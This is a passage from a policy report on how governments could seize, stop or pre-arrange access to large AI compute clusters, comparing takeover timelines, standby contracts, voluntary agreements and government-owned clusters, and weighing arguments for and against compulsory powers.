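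Conditions for that handover were unusually good. SpaceX was training its newest model at Colossus 2, so it had somewhere else to do its main work. Anthropic already ran its models on Nvidia chips, and it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month at the full rate, which also covers part of Colossus 2, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Google's contract with SpaceX, signed on June 5, allowed more time for fewer chips. It covers about 110,000, with capacity increasing through September, according to the filing quoted in robonomics's *SpaceX*. The companies chose these dates to suit their business, so they might have moved faster in an emergency.

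Either side can end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice, which gives some idea of how much time a large tenant expects to get for finding other chips. A government that wanted the cluster in three weeks would give the tenant less than a quarter of that time.

### Security clearance

Preparing the cluster for classified work could delay the government more than any other step. The people who run the cluster need clearances, and security officials have to approve the machines, the network and the building.

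In mid-2026, contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs. More than half of each wait came after setup and investigation, while officials decided whether to grant the clearance. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* gives lower averages of 205 and 92 days, but these cover the whole government and leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

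An operator with cleared staff can avoid most of this wait. Approving the transfer of someone who is already cleared takes up to two days within the Pentagon, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*. The council also estimates that about 80% of people undergoing vetting can start work on a preliminary decision, though not necessarily with access to secrets. The company itself needs a facility clearance. DCSA, the Pentagon's vetting agency, aims to complete vetting in 90% of facility cases within 14 days of receiving the paperwork, but this is a target, not its current performance.

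Approval of computers for classified work has become faster since early 2026. In May 2024 Microsoft started a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a network cut off from the internet. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that the project had taken 18 months, including the overhaul of an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa, and that the service still needed testing and accreditation. Newer AI suppliers told Reuters that the military now gets them onto secret and top-secret networks in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer, according to KSL's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*.

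In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks. They would be the obvious companies to approach first in an emergency. But the agreements cover the department's networks and don't make a commercial data center in Texas or Tennessee fit for classified work. Accrediting one might take two to five months from the time officials had access to the machines. The government could avoid the delay by keeping the job unclassified or by accepting a greater risk of leaks.

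### Loading the software and keeping it running

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another takes minutes on a system that is already approved and working. But people also have to reconnect the software that depends on the model and learn how the new one fails. A former Pentagon official told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. When the Pentagon was considering removing Claude in February, a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

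Starting a new training run takes more preparation than running a finished model. Engineers have to adapt the code to the chips and the network, load the training data, and test the whole system under load. jhallard guesses that a rival lab could repurpose an existing data center on the order of weeks, assuming it could get the site working. In a state takeover, loading and testing might add 4 to 10 days with the operator's help, because much of the preparation could happen while the tenants were leaving. A new team might need two to six weeks.

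Carefully bringing a government supercomputer into service can take months. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) reports that the last computing hardware for El Capitan arrived at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California in May 2024. Administrators had early access in June, the laboratory accepted the finished machine in October, and it moved to the classified network in March 2025. A program starting on thousands of machines at once can overwhelm the shared file system, so the laboratory had to tune a special tool to prevent this. El Capitan was a new design, and a commercial cluster already running should take much less time.

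After that, the cluster has to keep working. Meta's 54-day run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, from chip faults and other causes. Meta had automated most of the recovery, so its engineers had to make major repairs by hand only three times, and the run made progress more than 90% of the time.

At the same failure rate per chip, a training run on 100,000 chips would stop about once every half hour. If each restart took three minutes, the government would lose about 9% of its computing time, and if each took 20 minutes, about 40%, not counting work lost since the last save. A team that had the passwords but not the operator's recovery software could control the cluster and still get little out of it. Reaching stable operation might take one to three weeks with the existing staff and two to eight weeks without them. Using the cluster to search software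 for flaws would be much easier, because one failed server wouldn't stop the others.

Joining several seized sites into a single training run would also be difficult. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber and back, compared with millionths of a second inside one hall. Engineers can reduce the problem by having the chips exchange results less often. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, but it owned those sites and the network between them. A government that seized five companies' clusters would have to combine different chips, software and security systems, and might need new cables, so it would probably have to run the clusters separately for the first few months.

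### Two timelines

The table adds up these estimates in days from when officials start preparing the first order. The resisting company is assumed to refuse an order under 10 U.S.C. 4882 when the president considers war imminent.

| Milestone | Cooperative operator with government contracts | Operator whose owners or engineers resist |
|---|---|---|
| Order that gives the government the right to the chips | Day 1–3 | Day 3–25, after a refusal |
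| Officials inside the data center | Not needed | Day 4–27 |
| Working administrator access | Day 3–10 | Day 11–70 |
| Tenants' jobs saved and removed | Day 10–30 | Day 18–90 |
| New software and data loaded | Day 14–40 | Day 30–130 |
| Stable training run, unclassified | Day 21–60 | Day 45–190 |
| Classified work | Day 65–160 | Day 70–220, or later if staff need new clearances |

The cooperative range is close to the one or two months that Anthropic and SpaceX allowed for Colossus 1. A cooperative operator could also provide its idle chips in the first week, enough for many jobs that don't need the whole cluster. There is no comparable case for the other column, so its upper figures are much less certain. A court could order the government to leave before the run was stable, as the Supreme Court forced Truman to give up the steel mills after 55 days.

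Building a new cluster can take less time than seizing one against strong resistance. Epoch AI dates the start of construction at Colossus 1 to April 24, 2024, and estimates that 100,000 H100s were running there by September 2, a little over four months later. But xAI had an old factory to convert and a supply of new chips, and a government in an emergency might have neither.

### Why the staff matter

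Running a cluster depends on unwritten knowledge, such as which alarms engineers can ignore and which switch fails when the hall gets hot. Even the owner may not know how much depends on a site. In December 2022 Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, hurried to move its servers out of a data center in Sacramento. He later told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that nobody had warned him that the company's software contained 70,000 references to Sacramento. The rushed move contributed to failures on Twitter over the next two months.

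American law can force employees to hand over control of a cluster but can't easily force them to run it. A court order against a company also binds officers and employees who know about it, so a judge could hold an administrator who withholds a password in contempt and jail them. Deliberately damaging a computer system can be a federal crime punishable by up to 10 years in prison. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an administrator who had sabotaged his employer's network before quitting, rejecting his argument that his job authorized him to delete files.

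The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and courts don't normally order people to perform employment contracts. The Defense Production Act's priority power doesn't cover those contracts either. An engineer could hand over the passwords, resign, and refuse to explain how the system worked unless a court required testimony. The draft is an exception to the constitutional ban, but Congress would have to pass a law to restart it. China and France can require some specialists to stay in their jobs, though a reluctant engineer there could still work slowly.

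In jhallard's scenario, the staff deliver the model the government demanded but take twice as long as usual, because they stop working late and write memos to protect themselves. Such a slowdown would be harder to hide in a data center, where managers can measure how many chips are working. Still, a technician who replaced failed parts in two days instead of two hours could slow a large run without breaking any rule.

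The government also has some influence over individuals. Many AI researchers are foreigners on work visas, and jhallard suggests that officials could speed up or tighten visa renewals to steer them toward favored companies. This could backfire if the researchers left the country. Bonuses might work better. Paying 200 engineers $500,000 each would cost $100 million, about 5% of the estimated $2 billion needed to rent 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips for 90 days.

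Staff may become less important as AI takes over more of their work. jhallard argues that a lab run by 15 executives and automated systems would be easier to control than one that depended on 200 researchers, because governments know how to put pressure on executives. The same could be true of a data center whose software found and repaired most faults. But the government would then need control of that software, and its supplier could become the new obstacle.

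The speed of a takeover also depends on who resists. If only the owners object, officials could hire the engineers and get the passwords within days. If the engineers walk out, the company can't do much for the government even when its owners agree to help. The long end of the second timeline mainly applies when both owners and engineers refuse.

### Stopping a cluster is easier

A government that only wants to stop a training run can skip most of these steps, including saving the tenants' work, clearing staff and loading new software. An operator that obeyed could end the run in minutes and shut down the machines in an orderly way within hours.

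If the operator refused, the utility could cut off the site's electricity, often from a control room. Batteries would keep some equipment running for minutes, and diesel generators might last a day or two on the fuel stored there, but many AI data centers don't have enough backup power for all their chips. A site with its own gas turbines would be harder to stop, because officials would also have to close the gas supply or enter the building. Even so, once officials had a valid order, they could probably stop a resisting site in a few hours to three days, compared with at least six weeks before they could use the site themselves. Getting that order could take longer, since the federal electricity law doesn't clearly allow officials to cut off a data center because of what it is computing.

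Cutting the network connection is even quicker, but it wouldn't stop a training run inside one building. A sudden power cut would stop the run but destroy only the work since the last save. The company could resume when the power returned, or on another cluster if it had copied the files. To stop the project for good, the government would have to find those copies and watch other large clusters. It would also have to weigh the harm to tenants, because a data center used for training may also run services for hospitals or banks that a power cut would stop.

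### A plan to gather chips into monitored sites

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, with a detailed plan for monitoring most of the world's AI chips. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that believes superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. No government has adopted the treaty, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge in the introduction that this won't happen soon.

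The draft covers any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. Governments would have to find all such clusters, list them and gather them into declared sites that inspectors could visit. The main deadlines are:

- Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would finish gathering the chips and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and connections, with serial numbers where available.
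- It would update the register at least every 90 days.
- It would give at least 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and would need approval for the move.

Large data centers could stay in place and in private hands, but governments would have to move some smaller groups of chips into bigger sites. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take private chips under the Fifth Amendment and pay for them. A law would still have to authorize the taking.

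The 120-day deadline looks realistic for the largest sites, which intelligence agencies probably know about already. Inspectors would only need to check what the chips were doing, not run anything themselves, and a site would have to shut down if they couldn't verify its use. The deadline looks much harder to meet for small clusters, because 16 H100s fit in two ordinary servers, and companies and universities around the world own groups slightly larger than that. An owner could also split a cluster into smaller groups, which the draft forbids but inspectors might struggle to detect.

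Scher and colleagues want the chips in fewer places partly because they would be easier to watch and disable if a country broke the agreement. The same arrangement would help a government that wanted to use the chips itself, because it would know where every large cluster was and what hardware it contained, and its officials would already have been inside. The draft tries to discourage this by giving other countries access to the same information and requiring 12 months' notice of withdrawal. But a government that ignored the notice period could begin a takeover with much of the preparation done, although it would still need the operators' passwords and staff.

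## Could governments secure compute in advance instead of seizing it?

Governments can secure compute before a crisis by signing standby contracts, buying their own clusters, or attaching conditions to public land and money. For most military needs this would be faster than a seizure, because officials could settle prices, security and access beforehand. But these arrangements bind only the companies that accept them, and wouldn't stop a company determined to finish a dangerous training run. Some people therefore want to keep compulsory powers in reserve.

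### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The usual model for standby compute is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a group of aircraft that American airlines promise to the Pentagon for emergencies. Airlines join voluntarily, but the Pentagon can then compel them to provide aircraft and crews, according to The War Zone's *What The Civil Reserve Air Fleet Is And Why It's Been Activated*. As of August 2021, 24 airlines had committed 450 aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*.

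The fleet has three stages: Stage I for regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war, and Stage III for national mobilization. The head of US Transportation Command can activate any of them with the defense secretary's approval. Airlines then have 24, 48 or 72 hours to get their aircraft ready, depending on the stage. They keep flying and maintaining the planes, while the Air Force controls the missions.

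In return, the airlines get access to the Pentagon's peacetime transport business. To join the international part of the fleet, an airline must commit at least 40% of its suitable aircraft, with four flight crews for each. Military inspectors check its planes, training and maintenance before it gets a contract, and the Pentagon reviews its performance every six months.

The Pentagon activated Stage I on August 22, 2021, during the evacuation of Afghanistan. It was the third activation and covered 18 aircraft from six airlines (UPI, *Pentagon orders U.S. airlines to help evacuate people from Afghanistan*, 2021). Missions began the next day (Host, *US begins Civil Reserve Air Fleet missions*). The planes carried evacuees onward from transit points outside Afghanistan and made more than 420 flights (Federal Times, *US has planes, boats on call for emergencies*, 2023).

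The 2021 activation of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet was a fairly easy test. The Pentagon used 4% of the enrolled aircraft, kept them out of Kabul, and expected no major effect on commercial flights, according to its press release, which Joint Forces News published as *US DoD Activates Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (2021). A war that required most of the fleet would disrupt airlines and their passengers much more.

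### Standby contracts for chips

Major Katherine Carroll, a Space Force fellow at Georgetown University, wants the Pentagon to sign similar contracts with commercial data centers. She argues in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), republished by QOSHE, that stockpiling chips would leave expensive machines idle between crises and raise prices for everyone else. She would let the military run classified work on commercial chips in an emergency, relying on security software instead of separate buildings. Carroll accepts that such software isn't foolproof and that foreign nationals may work at commercial sites, but thinks the speed could be worth the risk.

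SCSP, a Washington think tank, has published a similar proposal for a "Strategic Compute Reserve". Companies would secure and certify their data centers in peacetime so that the sites could switch to classified work in a war. Certifying them early could avoid months of delay during a crisis.

Military demand for AI can rise suddenly. During the war with Iran, the US military's daily use of AI through its Maven targeting system grew about 45-fold, according to SCSP, to a peak of 20 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. That is still small by commercial standards. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or roughly 42 trillion a day. A contract for a tiny share of one large company's capacity could have covered the surge, provided the site was cleared for secret work.

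A standby contract for compute could also have stages. In the first, a cloud company might hand over 5,000 chips within a day by interrupting customers on cheap plans. In the second, it might provide 20,000 within three days, and in the third, a whole cluster within three weeks. The contract could require the company to commit a fixed number of engineers with security clearances, much as the airlines have to commit crews, and to hold regular drills that run the government's software on the machines.

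The airlines' form of payment might not work as well for big cloud companies, which depend much less on military business than charter airlines do, so the Pentagon might also have to pay them a fee. Renting 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for a year would cost about $8.3 billion at the November 2026 market price. If companies accepted a tenth of that to keep the chips on call, the government would pay about $830 million a year, plus rent whenever it used them.

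A reserve also can't be larger or more modern than the industry that supplies it. The Air Force's mobility chief has warned that a shortage of new widebody aircraft could weaken the air fleet, according to Aviation Week's *USAF*. Chips are scarce too, and Anthropic has at times had to ration access to its chatbot at peak hours, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). A company with no spare chips could keep its promise only by cutting off other customers, and their contracts would have to allow that.

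The government has considered such a reserve. A federal blueprint, *National Strategic Computing Reserve*, drew on a 2020 consortium that gave Covid researchers access to supercomputers. It compared the reserve to the air fleet and the Merchant Marine, according to OODA Loop's *Inspired by COVID-19 HPC Consortium, Cabinet-Level National Science and Technology Council's Blueprint*. In an August 2024 exercise, federal officials rehearsed two crises and examined what might keep agencies from taking part, according to Cohen and Patel's *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (2024). There is no public record of the government activating such a reserve.

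### Voluntary agreements between competitors

If several cloud companies had to split an emergency job, they would need to tell each other how many chips they had free and decide whose customers to move. Competitors who did this on their own could break antitrust law, but Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements that allow them to cooperate.

The government must first find a threat to national defense or to its preparedness programs. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, must also find that no approach less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. The companies have to keep records, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

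Companies that follow the agreement have a defense against antitrust lawsuits, unless their purpose was to violate antitrust law. They also have a defense against breach-of-contract claims if emergency action under the agreement was the main cause of the breach. A cloud company could use this defense against a displaced tenant, though it would still have to limit the tenant's losses as far as possible. Section 708 has no expiry date, so it would remain in force if Congress let the Act's main powers lapse on December 11.

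Under the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, shipping companies make standby commitments to provide the Pentagon with capacity in stages, and they get priority for its peacetime cargo. Setting up a new agreement during a crisis is slower than using an existing one. The agreement for medical supplies took effect in August 2020, about five months after President Trump declared a national emergency over Covid.

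No company has to join a voluntary arrangement, and cooperation can fail under pressure. The eastern railroads began pooling their equipment in late November 1917, and President Wilson took them over about a month later. Regular meetings among the largest cloud companies could also help them coordinate against smaller rivals, even with officials watching.

### Government-owned clusters

A government that owns a cluster doesn't have to displace other users or negotiate access. American spy agencies have less computing capacity of their own than they want. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in May 2026 that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy chips for them and had moved another $800 million to get some sooner. Congress still had to approve the $9 billion. At about $5 million for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips, that sum would buy roughly 130,000 chips, with nothing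 left for buildings or power.

SCSP puts the Pentagon's 2027 budget request for AI infrastructure at nearly $30 billion. Budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop describe hardened data centers at several sites, all approved for top-secret information, and a first set of chips for them. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that one $4.2 billion program is called "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", meaning compute that the government owns and controls outright.

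The government could also buy chips under Title III of the Defense Production Act. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) argues that the government could use these chips to build a public cloud for research and other public purposes. This would partly address Carroll's objection to stockpiling, since researchers could use the chips until the military needed them. But the fund that pays for Title III purchases has a cap of $750 million, not counting the current year's appropriations. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, that would buy about 19,000 to 25,000 B200 chips, without servers or networking. A larger program would need money from Congress.

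### OpenAI's letter on strategic compute

On May 26, 2026, OpenAI asked the leaders of both parties in Congress to address what it calls a shortage of "strategic compute". In the letter, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), defines strategic compute as a dedicated, ready supply of chips, data centers, energy infrastructure and technical operators. Lehane argues that the government has to secure this capacity before it needs it, because new models arrive every few months while new compute takes much longer.

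The letter doesn't specify who would own the capacity. Lehane asks for compute that is "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control", which could mean government clusters or private ones under long contracts. The government could use it when "national security and public purpose demand it", but Lehane doesn't say which official would decide, what would count as an emergency, or how large the capacity or its budget would be.

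In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that governments could build and own compute, or buy a lot of it and decide how to use it, according to CIOL's *Let the market decide*. He wrote that a "strategic national reserve of computing power" should benefit the government, not private companies, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue*.

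Lehane compares strategic compute with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of crude oil, but acknowledges differences. The main one is that oil keeps for decades, while a compute reserve would need new machines every few years and couldn't store unused computing time. A better example in the letter is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the laboratory already had the machine, it could run OpenAI's o3 model securely when the model became available.

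OpenAI would benefit if the government followed this advice, because more public compute would mean more places to run its models. It had earlier asked for federal land and long-term federal agreements to buy compute, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Urges Federal Land Use for AI Infrastructure in DOE Proposal*. Such purchases could help pay for data centers that companies already wanted to build. In her earlier *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren*, Elizabeth Warren worried that the company was laying the groundwork for government guarantees.

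As of December 5, 2026, neither the congressional leaders nor the White House has replied publicly. The administration had already approved the $9 billion request when Lehane wrote, so it evidently agreed that spy agencies were short of chips. In November 2025, White House adviser David Sacks promised "no federal bailout for AI", according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*. But he was talking about support for private companies, and the government could buy compute without guaranteeing anyone's debts.

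### Conditions on land, power and subsidies

In November 2026 the US Army offered to lease land at nine bases to data center developers. It will consider only proposals that include power generation, according to *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that developers must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. In March the Army had already chosen companies for sites at Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground, according to DefenseScoop.

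The reported emergency condition covers electricity, not chips, but a lease could reserve compute in the same way. The Army might charge less rent in return for the right to use 10% of the chips on 48 hours' notice. The developer, its lenders and its tenants would know about this condition before they signed, so they could account for it in their prices. The government could attach a similar clause to loans or other support for energy projects. The European Union's Chips Act already allows a similar exchange, in which some companies can agree to accept priority orders in return for public money.

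Such conditions can apply only to new projects, so they would do little in a crisis that came next year. They also have to bind the right company, because a promise from a developer that owned only the building wouldn't oblige the cloud company inside to give anyone an account.

### How the options compare

The ratings in this table are inferences, because no government has used any of these methods to obtain a large AI cluster in an emergency.

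| Option | Speed | Cost to the government | Reliability under stress | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby contract | Days for part of a certified site | A fee or peacetime business, plus rent when used | Good up to the agreed amount | Published terms, inspections and drills |
| Voluntary agreement | Months to set up, then days | Low, plus rent | Weak if companies decline to take part | Attorney general and Federal Trade Commission |
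| Government-owned cluster | Hours once it is running, but a year or more to build | Highest | Strong, but limited in size | Congress, through the budget |
| Conditions on land, power or subsidies | Days, but only at new sites | Lower rent, or the cost of the subsidy | Good if they bind the company that runs the chips | Depends on whether the terms are public |
| Compulsory takeover | Three weeks to six months for a whole cluster | Compensation and legal costs | Reaches companies that never agreed, but poor if staff resist | Courts, often after the fact |

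A government could combine a modest cluster of its own for secret work with standby contracts for sudden increases in demand. Spreading this capacity over several sites would be wise. Drones hit three Amazon Web Services facilities in March 2026, according to DefenseScoop, and a data center is a more attractive target when it works for the military in wartime.

### The case for keeping compulsory powers

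In a long war, a government could need more chips than its contracts cover. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, says a wartime shortage of compute would be "catastrophic" (Ma 2026, *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*). Defense Secretary Hegseth was prepared to threaten compulsion even over a contract dispute. His technology chief, Emil Michael, argues that one private company shouldn't control the military's rules (Toh and Mullins 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). War on the Rocks has published a warning that missions increasingly depend on companies' service agreements.

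However, a takeover is a slow way to get chips from an unwilling company, so speed is a better argument for signing contracts early. Negotiation can also work after a dispute. In May 2026, officials said the National Security Agency was finalizing a contract for Anthropic's models that left out the "any lawful use" terms the Pentagon had demanded. Compulsion makes more sense as a backup for a war that outlasts the contracts, and even then priority orders would probably meet much of the need.

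Aschenbrenner and other supporters of a single national project want the government to pool the country's compute and protect it from spies, but Aschenbrenner considers nationalization unnecessary. The state-led effort that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024 would coordinate private companies' work, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*. Congress could offer companies enough money to join voluntarily. The hardest company to recruit would be one that believed it was about to win the race, and money might not persuade it.

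Contracts are least useful for stopping a dangerous run, because a company that wanted to continue wouldn't agree to stop. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want governments to gather chips into monitored sites partly for this reason. Critics of seizure can make a strong case that a government needs only the power to forbid the run, inspect the site and cut off its electricity, but American law doesn't clearly provide that power in peacetime. Congress could write a narrow law granting it, which would be safer than stretching one meant for factories or power shortages.

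### The case against

Critics worry that companies will build less if the government can take what they build. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy. In August 2026 a group of senators asked for a public, durable framework on access to AI models, arguing in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that clear standards would preserve incentives to build while letting the government act quickly. Defenders of compulsory powers can point out that the Act has existed since 1950 and that American companies are spending about $670 billion on clusters this year, despite the Pentagon's threat in February. But investors may think a seizure is unlikely, and could react very differently to a real one.

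A more practical objection, raised by both jhallard and the Cairo Review, is that state control could drive researchers away. The strongest evidence against this is that most managers and workers stayed at the plants President Roosevelt seized. A data center's technicians may also care less than AI researchers about who uses the chips. But workers at the seized plants had fewer attractive alternatives than today's engineers, so a government would probably have to offer generous pay.

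A president could also use these powers to punish a company. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, so the risk is real. The argument for Michael's side is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and Lin's ruling shows that courts can restrain officials. She suspended the measures about a month after the government acted, but another court upheld a separate measure against Anthropic. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring written reasons, automatic expiry and a quick hearing before a judge.

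Finally, pooling compute could give a few people too much power. Noahpinion warns against creating any system that might do this, and the AI Futures Project now wants to spread advanced AI across more companies and countries. Supporters of state control can reply that five American companies already own 71% of the world's AI compute and that their executives are unelected, but those companies compete with one another and have no armies. Standby contracts with several companies, each for a limited share of its chips, would give the government emergency capacity without putting most of the country's compute under one authority.
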